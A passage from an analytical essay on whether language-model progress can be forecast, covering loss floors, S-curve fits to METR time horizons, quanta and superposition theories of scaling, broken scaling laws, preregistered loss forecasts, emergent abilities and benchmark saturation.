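A reliable estimate of the floor would still help a forecaster a great deal, because the compute needed for an improvement depends heavily on how close the floor is. Hoffmann's unrounded constants imply that excess loss falls as about C^(−0.155) when a developer divides compute well between parameters and tokens. At that rate, lowering DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss by 0.01 nats per byte, or 3 per cent, would take about 2.6 times as much compute if the floor is 0.260 and about 420 times as much if it is 0.317. These figures are illustrative, since the exponent comes from other models and other text, but a forecaster who doesn't know the floor could easily misjudge the compute needed by a factor of a hundred.

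Knowing the floor would also make the rest of the curve easier to fit. It would rule out many of the equally good fits that Mlodozeniec and Frei found, because a higher floor could no longer compensate for a steeper slope.

To turn a loss floor into a date, a forecaster has to choose how close to the floor counts as a plateau, since a power law never reaches it, and assume how quickly compute will grow. If a plateau means loss within 0.01 of the floor, a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 25,000 times as much compute to reach it on the refit, and about 3 million times as much on the unrounded 2022 constants. If compute grew tenfold every two years, that would take roughly nine years in the first case and thirteen in the second. A stricter or looser definition of "plateau" would move both dates by years.

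One practical sign that a model is close to the floor is that all reasonable ways of dividing compute between parameters and tokens work about equally well. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that this follows from Hoffmann's formula, because the parameter and token terms are both small there. On the refit, a developer with enough compute for a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens could train a model four times larger on a quarter of the data and raise the loss by only 0.006 nats per token. This difference would be hard to detect, since Besiroglu and colleagues could recover losses only to within 0.01.

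We also can't tell from the floor what the remaining loss consists of. If 5 per cent of DeepSeek's loss is removable, that part might come mostly from trivia or mostly from reasoning. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that even a small reduction in loss near the floor could significantly improve what a model can do. Progress could also stall well above the floor, since a curve may bend without warning.

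Finally, developers can change the floor by changing the text. Replacing forum chat with worked mathematics, for example, gives a model a different floor. Estimates for web text also don't apply when a company measures loss on its own code, as OpenAI does.

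## Whether a levelling-off can be seen before it arrives

For mathematical reasons, the start of a bend is a poor guide to where the best-known kind of levelling-off curve will flatten. It is therefore little help to a forecaster who doesn't know the loss floor.

### An S-curve hides its ceiling

Many things that grow quickly and then stop, such as epidemics, roughly follow an S-curve:

y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀))).

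K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the midpoint, when y reaches half of K. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the formula is very nearly

y ≈ K × exp(−r × t₀) × exp(r × t).

Well before its midpoint t₀, a logistic curve y with ceiling K and growth rate r is nearly exponential. Early data determine r from how fast y grows and the product K × exp(−r × t₀) from its height, but they can't determine K and t₀ separately. If K doubles and the midpoint moves later by ln 2 / r, the product stays the same and the curve fits the early data about equally well. That delay is one early doubling time, so a ceiling a thousand times higher moves the midpoint only about ten doubling times later.

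The table shows a quantity that at first doubles every year. The midpoint is in year 10 for the lower ceiling and year 11 for the higher one.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 200 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| 10 | 50 | 67 | 100 |
| 12 | 80 | 133 | 400 |

In year 6 the two S-curves differ by only 3 per cent. In general, when an S-curve has reached 5 per cent of its ceiling, it is 5 per cent below the pure exponential and its growth rate has fallen by 5 per cent. At the midpoint the growth rate has halved. A lengthening doubling time is therefore the sign to look for, but the change is slight until the curve is fairly close to its ceiling.

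### Turning points in epidemics

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, tested this problem on Spain's first wave of Covid-19. They used a model in which people enter and leave lockdown, and fitted it to daily case numbers up to 29 March 2020, when growth had clearly slowed. The model matched the past well, but different parameter values that fit the data led to opposite futures. They estimated a 26 per cent chance that the lockdown would bring cases to a peak and a 74 per cent chance that it would only slow their growth. Cases did peak, around 18 April, but Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the outcome is a poor test of the forecast.

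By their median estimates, cases first doubled about every 1.7 days and would eventually have doubled about every 31 days. Such a slowdown can be misleading, because the curve bends sharply but doesn't level off until there are no more people to infect.

Better data would not have solved the problem. When Castro and colleagues generated error-free data from the model itself, using parameter values that lead to no peak, fitting the model to those data still gave a wide range of possible futures and a 3 per cent chance of a peak. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

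Other outbreaks were similar. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, found that its method could detect turning points 5 to 10 days after they happened. For the wave that turned on 24 May, the method estimated a final total of 223 cases using data up to 25 May, and 271 using four more days of data. The estimate later settled near 249.

*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size of Brazil's Zika outbreak settled only once the data went slightly past the turning point. Knowing how Zika spreads partly made up for the lack of later data. Mosquitoes carry the virus and become scarce from May, so the turning point probably had to come before then. When the researchers assumed a date closer to the real turning point, their estimate of the final size was also closer to the correct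 figure. For language models, the equivalent would be knowing when text or chips will run short.

### S-curves fitted to AI progress

The best-known attempt to fit an S-curve to AI uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half of the time. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes. METR reported in 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

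Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon results for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and found a midpoint of 6 June 2025. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, so on this fit horizons would never exceed double their June 2025 level. The researchers fitted the curve to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, not to make a forecast of their own, and they said the data alone could not rule out either exponential growth or a levelling-off.

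The S-curve fitted far more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they had chosen it to minimise errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR's line minimises errors in the horizon's logarithm. They acknowledged that the two were not directly comparable. A 10 per cent error is 24 seconds for a model with a 4-minute horizon and 24 minutes for a model with a 4-hour one. After squaring, the second error counts 3,600 times as much as the first, so the newest models largely determined the curve. Only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed midpoint.

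The measurements are also much too imprecise to distinguish one ceiling from another. *How to game the METR plot* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is about eleven times the bottom, but measurements would have to be accurate to about 3 per cent to distinguish the ceilings in the table in year 6.

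Newer models soon departed from the simple S-curve. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released already failed to fit the projected flattening. METR's plot kept rising exponentially until its last entry, Claude Mythos, in May 2026, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Time horizons were also growing faster than before, whereas their doubling time would have lengthened if they were near the ceiling of an S-curve. *METR Time Horizons* reports growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but forecasts a slower pace once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute.

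Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. This puts the midpoints in November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. METR's plot ends a month too early to test the later date. The earlier date fits badly with OpenAI's loss record, in which pretraining sped up in 2026. Ge and colleagues are still right that if a trend is made of several technologies that each level off, exponential growth lasts only as long as new ones keep arriving.

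Most of the disagreement about the future comes from the choice of curve. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's results statistically using four curve shapes, which fit about equally well. For each shape, the table gives the average date of reaching each of two very long time horizons.

| Shape | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
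| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law in time | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

A commenter objected that METR's results for older models, going back to 2019, would rule out some of these curves. The author added those models, and the curves still fit about equally well. A fairer way to choose between curves is to test each on data it was not fitted to, as Epoch AI did when looking for a speed-up.

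The unit of measurement can also produce a bend. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI models, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady progress in ability would look faster over the first range than over the second.

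For people who don't trust any model of AI progress, Astral Codex Ten suggests falling back on Lindy's Law, which says that a trend can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. If it has lasted seven years, the chance that it ends within two more is 2 / (7 + 2), or 22 per cent. The rule's weakness is that the result depends on when someone decides the trend began. The seven years are counted from 2019. If the trend is instead counted from the first reasoning models in September 2024, it will have lasted only two and a quarter years by December 2026, and the chance that it ends within two more rises to 47 per cent.

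### When a list of features runs out

Knowing why loss follows a power law might help predict when gains will level off. In one family of theories, the power law arises because models learn many things, starting with the most useful.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) call these quanta, meaning pieces of knowledge or skills that a model either has or lacks. The derivation has three steps.

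1. Suppose the share of predictions that depend on the k-th most useful piece is proportional to k^−(α+1).
2. A model that has learned the first n pieces still makes errors wherever it needs one of the others. Adding up their shares gives an excess loss proportional to n^−α.
3. If every piece takes up about the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, so excess loss falls as N^−α.

To test the idea, they trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed such a law. Each task was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits was odd or even. The networks learned each task abruptly, but the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly, as a power law.

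Real language models fit the theory less closely. Loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083 in the six smaller Pythia models that Michaud and colleagues tested, but the loss of the seventh and largest departed from it. Predictions of most tokens also improved at several model sizes, so if the theory is right, each prediction must depend on several pieces. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

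Zhao and Ren derive a similar law for training data, in which a feature's frequency and its importance can fall at different rates. If the frequency of the r-th feature falls as r^−ζ and its contribution to loss as r^−β, excess loss falls with the amount of data D as D^(−(β − 1)/ζ). With both exponents at 1.4, for example, excess loss falls as D^−0.29. If features become rare faster than they become unimportant, the gains from data come more slowly.

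These derivations assume that the list never ends. If it ends after M features, the features beyond M drop out of the sum, and excess loss becomes proportional to

n^−α − M^−α.

The table compares a list of 10 billion features with an endless one, using an exponent of 0.1. The floor is 1.70 for the finite list and 1.60 for the endless one.

| Features learned | Loss, finite list | Loss, endless list |
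|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.851 | 1.851 |
| 100 million | 1.758 | 1.758 |
| 1 billion | 1.726 | 1.726 |
| 10 billion | 1.700 | 1.700 |
| 100 billion | 1.700 | 1.679 |
| 1 trillion | 1.700 | 1.663 |

The losses are identical up to the last feature, because subtracting a constant from a power law has the same effect as lowering its floor. A researcher who fitted a power law to the first three rows would get a perfect fit and a floor of 1.60, when the loss was about to stop falling at 1.70, and more precise measurements would not reveal the error.

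Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out in full how power-law scaling ends for a simple kind of network trained on data generated by M hidden variables. Loss follows the usual power laws as long as the model and the training set are both much smaller than M. In a simulation with M = 1,000, the loss dropped rapidly to zero when the number of training examples reached 1,000.

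They suggested measuring M by fitting their formula, which also subtracts a constant, to language models. Their simulated data had no unpredictable part, so the true floor was zero and the subtracted constant was visible. In real text the floor is unknown, and a fit could not separate the constant from it. Someone who knew the true floor would get an early warning, though it would look like progress speeding up. In the example above, the slope of excess loss on logarithmic axes would have doubled by the time the model had learned 10 million of the 10 billion features.

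When data is the limit, the levelling-off is a little more gradual. Whether a model has seen a given feature is a matter of chance, and Zhao and Ren's formula implies that a feature expected to appear once in the training data has a 37 per cent chance of being absent. The chance falls to 5 per cent if the feature is expected 3 times, and to about 0.005 per cent if it is expected 10 times. So the loss from unseen features would largely disappear over a tenfold increase in data, after following a power law through many earlier tenfold increases.

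### Interference instead of a list

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) suggests a different explanation, based on the superposition discussed earlier. In this account, a model represents all its features from the start, but they interfere with each other because it has too few dimensions. Larger models predict better because their wider layers reduce the interference.

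Liu and colleagues trained small networks to represent many features in fewer dimensions and then recover them. When the training settings discouraged superposition, in which features share dimensions, the networks represented only the most common features, and loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. When the settings encouraged superposition, loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width for a wide range of frequencies. The reason is geometric, since the squared overlap between well-spread directions in m dimensions is about 1/m.

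Four families of open language models behaved similarly, with the size-dependent part of their loss falling with width m as m^−0.91, close to the predicted m^−1. The evidence has gaps because the small networks have no layers for processing text, and the comparison with real models treats each token as a feature.

This theory has no list that can run out. Interference could vanish only if a layer had as many dimensions as features. For ν features in a layer with m dimensions, the lowest possible squared overlap between their directions is almost exactly 1/m − 1/ν. With 10 billion features and GPT-3's width of 12,288, 1/ν is about a millionth of 1/m, so width could grow enormously before the curve changed.

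Cost would stop developers sooner. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew as width to the power 2.52, so doubling the width to halve the interference takes about 5.7 times as many parameters, and about 33 times as much compute if training data grows in proportion. Liu and colleagues conclude that this kind of scaling is already reaching its limits because it is inefficient. They note that models between 70 and 700 billion parameters have mostly grown deeper, not wider. They expect the processing done by successive layers to become the bottleneck, but they did not study how the loss from that processing scales.

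One kind of theory thus predicts that gains will stop suddenly, and the other that they will gradually become worse value for money. Both predict a power law before then, so a good power-law fit can't show which is right. The list is even harder to see under the interference theory, because the rate at which loss falls barely depends on how common the features are.

### Breaks in a scaling curve

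Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that change slope. With a single break it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f).

For loss, a is the floor and x could be compute. The break is at x = d. Far below it, the last bracket is almost exactly 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Far above it, the exponent is c₀ + c₁, so a negative c₁ means progress slows. The smaller the constant f, the sharper the change.

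The next table shows how far excess loss rises above the old power law when the exponent drops by 0.1.

| Compute relative to the break | Gradual break (f = 1) | Sharp break (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.0% | less than a billionth of 1% |
| One half | 4.1% | 0.001% |
| At the break | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Ten times | 27% | 26% |

Careful experiments might detect a gradual break at a tenth of the compute at which it occurs. A sharp break with the same eventual effect cannot be detected even at half the compute, because its effect there is only 0.001 per cent, far smaller than the random differences between training runs. Infinitely many values of d and c₁ would fit the earlier points equally well. The end of a finite list is a sharp break, and so is any sudden improvement.

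Caballero and colleagues compared the formula with four older ones, and it extrapolated best on 75 per cent of language tasks and 69 per cent of image tasks. But most of their tests cover the region around a single break, where the smaller runs can already show traces of it. With enough breaks, the formula can also fit any smooth curve, so a close fit to past results is weak evidence that it will predict future ones.

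*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes these extrapolations as inherently uncertain and proposes a Bayesian method in place of a single best curve. This better reflects the range of possible futures, but it can't remove the problem. A Bayesian forecaster has to assume in advance how common breaks are, and for sharp breaks the earlier data can't correct that assumption.

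### Forecasts of loss that came true

Forecasts of loss have been accurate when developers changed only the scale. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

The best public test is Delphi, a set of open models that Will Held presented in 2026. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes models at twelve levels of compute, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, with three runs from different random starting values at every level except the highest. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2 per cent of the largest model's final loss, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. On a loss of 2.25, that would be an error of about 0.005.

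The Marin project, which hosts the Delphi models, also preregistered a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Liang (2026) reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the actual loss was lower. This was strictly a forecasting error, but a lower loss than predicted is not a sign of levelling off.

These tests kept the model design, training data and training recipe the same from the small runs to the large one, whereas commercial developers often change all three between generations. Delphi's largest run also used only a third of GPT-3's compute, a level other developers had passed six years earlier, so an unknown break in the trend was unlikely at that scale. The GPT-4 forecast was a harder test in this respect because it went beyond any model OpenAI had trained before.

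Even if no break occurs, an error in the exponent affects a forecast more the further it extrapolates. Zhao and Ren show that the effect is proportional to the logarithm of the distance. If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the predicted excess loss is off by about 2 per cent at ten times the compute, 6 per cent at 300 times and 10 per cent at 10,000 times. Small errors in loss correspond to larger errors in compute. At the exponent of 0.155 from Hoffmann's experiments, a developer who was 6 per cent too optimistic about excess loss would need about 44 per cent more compute than planned.

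The range of the small runs also matters. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an online tool covering a later training stage of the same models, lets users remove the largest runs from the fit. Predictions for runs of 10²¹ and 10²² operations get worse when the fit includes only runs up to 2 × 10²⁰ operations, and the fit fails if the cutoff is much lower.

A forecast for a run ten times larger than the last one, with the same data and recipe, is therefore likely to be good. A plateau in loss may be much further away. Even the nearer of the two estimates from Hoffmann's experiments, a 25,000-fold increase in compute, is beyond the range these forecasts covered. The usual margins of error also leave out the chance of a sharp break along the way.

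## Whether falling loss predicts what models can do

Most people care about a forecast of loss only if they can use it to predict what the next model will be able to do. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2022, when some reported that large models had abilities that small models lacked entirely.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 survey by Jason Wei and colleagues, calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nobody could predict such an ability by extending the smaller models' scores, because those scores show no trend. In one of the survey's examples, a model has to decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at their largest sizes. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and used about eight times GPT-3's training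 compute, did better than guessing. Anyone judging by GPT-3 would have thought that scaling did not help with this task.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 reply by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and a model earns a point only if all 20 are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

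| Accuracy per token | Loss per answer token | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 82% |

The model improves in every row, but the score rises little at first and then steeply. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 has nearly a one in three chance of getting every answer wrong, so researchers could easily conclude that it lacks the ability.

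Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One rule requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved gradually instead of jumping. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh scoring rule. Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that loss on the correct answers often improved while scores were still flat.

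This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. Someone who asks for a computer program wants one that runs, and a program with 19 correct tokens out of 20 may not. A forecaster also still has to predict when accuracy per token will be high enough. To be right half of the time, a model needs about 96.6 per cent accuracy per token for a 20-token answer and about 99.65 per cent for a 200-token answer. If a forecaster expects 99.5 per cent and the model reaches 99.0, it will get 13 per cent of 200-token answers right instead of the predicted 37 per cent.

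Long tasks work in a similar way. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, divides a task into steps that must all succeed. If a model has a 99 per cent chance of completing each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it has an even chance of finishing 693. A small improvement on each step can therefore greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. However, the speaker does not define a step, and without a definition nobody can measure the chance in advance.

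For the 2024 paper *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same text, with the same tokenizer and design. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On some tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a threshold. This pattern remained under continuous scoring, which makes some other sudden jumps disappear. Loss was therefore a good guide to ability under controlled conditions, but the researchers could find the threshold only by training models that crossed it.

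### Predicting the score on a particular test

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though the answer is often a single letter. Schaeffer and another group of colleagues examined why in a 2024 paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Using five families of models and twelve tests, they traced how the final score is calculated from the probability of the correct answer. Each step of the calculation weakened the relationship between compute and performance.

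Falling loss does not reliably predict test scores, mainly because a score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 20 per cent and the most likely wrong answer 10 per cent. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the same two answers 30 and 35 per cent and gets the question wrong, although its loss on the correct answer is lower, at 1.20 compared with 1.61. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to know how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale, which a curve of average loss does not show.

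*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, a 2025 paper by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, reanalysed published results on 46 tasks and found that test scores followed a predictable trend on only 39 per cent of them. On the others, scores jumped, got worse, moved erratically or showed no trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could alter the pattern completely. The models were small by current standards, and larger ones might behave more regularly on tasks that the small ones could barely attempt.

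Zhang and colleagues' boundary, the level of performance that 98 per cent of models fall below with a given amount of compute, was more stable than this. They also compared it with the scores of base models. On MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge, base models were already close to the boundary. On tests of hard mathematics and instruction-following they were far below it, so most of what models could eventually do on those tests came from later training. The boundary rose consistently with compute, although base models with more compute sometimes scored lower than those with less.

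Even so, compute improved the forecasts only moderately. The share of newer models scoring below the boundary differed from the intended 98 per cent by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for a boundary set at the same score for every model regardless of compute.

Scores are hardest to forecast on tests where all the small models score close to zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a way to forecast these scores by giving the small models help, such as a worked solution with some of the words hidden. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, unaided models in the Delphi series scored near zero until they had about 10²² operations of training. With half the words visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7 per cent.

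Help and compute turned out to be roughly interchangeable. The researchers described accuracy with an S-curve,

accuracy ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × log C + b × H + c))),

where H is the amount of help and a, b and c are fitted constants (the full formula also adjusts the top and bottom of the curve). If a certain amount of help is worth a hundredfold increase in compute, a small model with help shows roughly what a model with a hundred times its compute would do without it. The forecaster fits the curve to small models at many levels of help, then sets H to zero to predict how a large model will do alone.

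In the most accurate version, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced the choice of each token. A curve fitted to models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations predicted the score of the model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9 per cent. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models missed by 13 points, and still missed by 12 when models trained with up to 10²² operations were added. Across several model families and three tests, the median error was 4.3 points with the stronger model and 21 without it.

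This is an advance in forecasting, since the small models' unaided scores contained almost no information. But the method requires an existing test, along with either its solutions or a stronger model that can solve it. The main comparison also leaves out cases where every model scored zero, so it gives little evidence of how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

OpenAI had some success with a similar problem in 2023. It predicted both GPT-4's loss and how often the model would solve a subset of the programming problems in a test called HumanEval, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For the programming problems, OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the rate itself. OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that misled forecasters. Larger models had been doing worse on a test of whether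 a decision was sensible given what was known at the time, but GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

### Ability can rise while loss stands still

Every forecast of ability from loss has to assume something about what happens after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, a model attempts a problem, a program or another model checks the result, and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. A base model might solve a problem in five attempts out of a hundred because it imitates careless writers as well as careful ones. If training makes the successful approach its usual one, the model can solve far more problems. The published loss doesn't reflect this improvement, because developers measure it on the base model.

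Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, used OpenAI's losses to show how much models with similar losses can differ in capability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures from Kaplan's post of 4 December. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, and scored 130, 133 and 140.

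When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would mean tasks about twenty times as long. The conversion is rough because Anthropic's version of the index may not match the public one exactly, though the two seem close. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1.

Loss still made a difference. GPT-4.5 reached a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, ten points more than GPT-4o. Neither is a reasoning model, so the comparison suggests that better pretraining improves ability when later training is broadly similar. But GPT-4.5 scored 12 points less than o3 despite its lower loss. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a minimum for what a model can do, but not a maximum. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

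According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan warned that companies might get round a limit on loss by changing their training so that loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. A company could also make such a change for innocent reasons, and outsiders who saw only the loss curve might mistake the worse loss for a slowdown.

A plateau in loss therefore doesn't imply a plateau in ability, at least while reinforcement learning can still improve models. It is less certain how widely those improvements apply. Epoch AI points out that mathematics and programming are natural targets for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress on tasks whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much after reasoning models arrived, and most available measures barely cover those tasks.

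The timing of the gains also varies between companies. The writer nostalgebraist (2024) breaks down the ECI record by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that is still running. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up was the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which came later there than at OpenAI, though many people attributed the speed-up to AI systems helping with research. If so, a forecaster who took Anthropic's speed-up for a new source of growth would expect too much from it.

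### Why test scores did not speed up with loss in 2026

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall four to ten times as fast, depending on how one fits the trend, but neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), which METR had introduced in November, showed a matching change. This is puzzling if loss measures something close to intelligence.

Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures in a METR note of 5 December, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. They think models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which include the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A model that uses these tokens better can score higher even if its base model predicts text no better than before.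 Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they measure the combined effect of better text prediction and better token use. The researchers suggest that the balance between these two kinds of progress has changed over time at OpenAI.

An index that combines gains from better base models with gains from better use of their output could hide a speed-up in the base models. Suppose it rises by 14 points a year, with 2 points from base models and 12 from use of output. If the next year brings 8 points from base models and 6 from use of output, the index still rises by 14, even though loss would show a sharp change.

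The explanation fits the earlier period well, since o1 and o3 scored far above GPT-4o at the same loss and also reason at length before answering. For 2026 it works only if progress in using output slows by about as much as progress in pretraining speeds up, which would be a coincidence. That might happen if a company moved staff and computers from the first to the second. Researchers could test the idea by limiting every model to equally short answers. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should improve faster in 2026, as loss does. METR reviews such notes less than its reports, and this one offers only a possible explanation.

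There are other possible explanations. OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code, so the improvement may be greater there than on the wider range of tasks in the indices. Comparisons that use the best model from any company could also miss a change at a single company. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has taken the ECI lead that OpenAI held after 2024, so faster pretraining at OpenAI would not necessarily have raised the top score.

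### When a test runs out of hard questions

It is also possible that ability sped up and the tests failed to register it. Epoch AI finds that tests tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that leading models score so high that the test can no longer tell them apart. The ECI combines many tests to get round this. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and relates them by

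score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (ability − difficulty))),

where s controls how sharply the score rises. The next table applies this to an imaginary series of models whose ability grows by exactly one unit a year. The easier test has a difficulty of 3 and the harder one a difficulty of 8, with s equal to 1 for both.

| Year | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.2% |
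| 4 | 73% | 2% |
| 6 | 95% | 12% |
| 8 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 88% |

The models improved at the same rate throughout, but someone with only the easier test would see progress stop after year 6, while someone with only the harder one would see almost no progress until year 4 and then a sudden new ability.

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78 per cent on practice papers for an American school mathematics competition, but only 19 per cent on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. FrontierMath scores could therefore still show differences between better models when scores on the competition papers had little room left to rise.

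Combining tests helps only if some of them are still hard. If every test is nearly saturated, the difference between two strong models depends on a handful of questions. In the table, the models of years 8 and 10 differ by about six questions in a thousand on the easier test. Mistakes in the questions or small changes in the calculation could easily exceed that difference.

In March, METR (2026) reported that its time horizon estimates were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models approached the limit of its tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those for earlier models less. An analyst could mistake a correction of that size for a slowdown among the newest models.

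Some tests have a ceiling below 100 per cent, however many hard questions they contain. About 9 per cent of the questions in Li's quiz on obscure facts were faulty, so even a perfectly informed model would probably have scored little more than 91 per cent. Missing information also limits scores. If questions each have two equally likely answers and contain no clue to which is right, no model can average more than 50 per cent on them.

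Majumdar distinguishes uncertainty that more information could remove from uncertainty that it could not, and this distinction also applies to test scores. When scores stop rising, researchers therefore need to look at the remaining errors. If the best models all give the same answer and that answer differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong. If the models fail because they lack a document, a search tool may help more than a larger model would.

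Zhang and colleagues found that scores on some of their six tests quickly reached a stable ceiling that depended on the size of the model, while in mathematics the ceiling kept rising as developers improved their methods. A plateau in one score is therefore weak evidence of a plateau in ability unless harder tests of the same skill, with reliable answers, also level off.

### Did anyone predict which abilities would appear?

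Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss is almost certainly true if taken literally. OpenAI published its loss scale only in November 2026, and the scale measures loss on private code, so outsiders had no scale to use for predictions. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company has tracked this loss privately since at least 2019. Its employees could have made such forecasts, but none from before the abilities appeared seems to be public.

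The remark would be too strong as a general claim about forecasting ability. OpenAI predicted part of GPT-4's programming score from much smaller models, and van Adrichem and colleagues predicted a school mathematics score to within 3 points. But both forecasts used compute to predict performance on a named test, and neither covered what else the larger model would be able to do.

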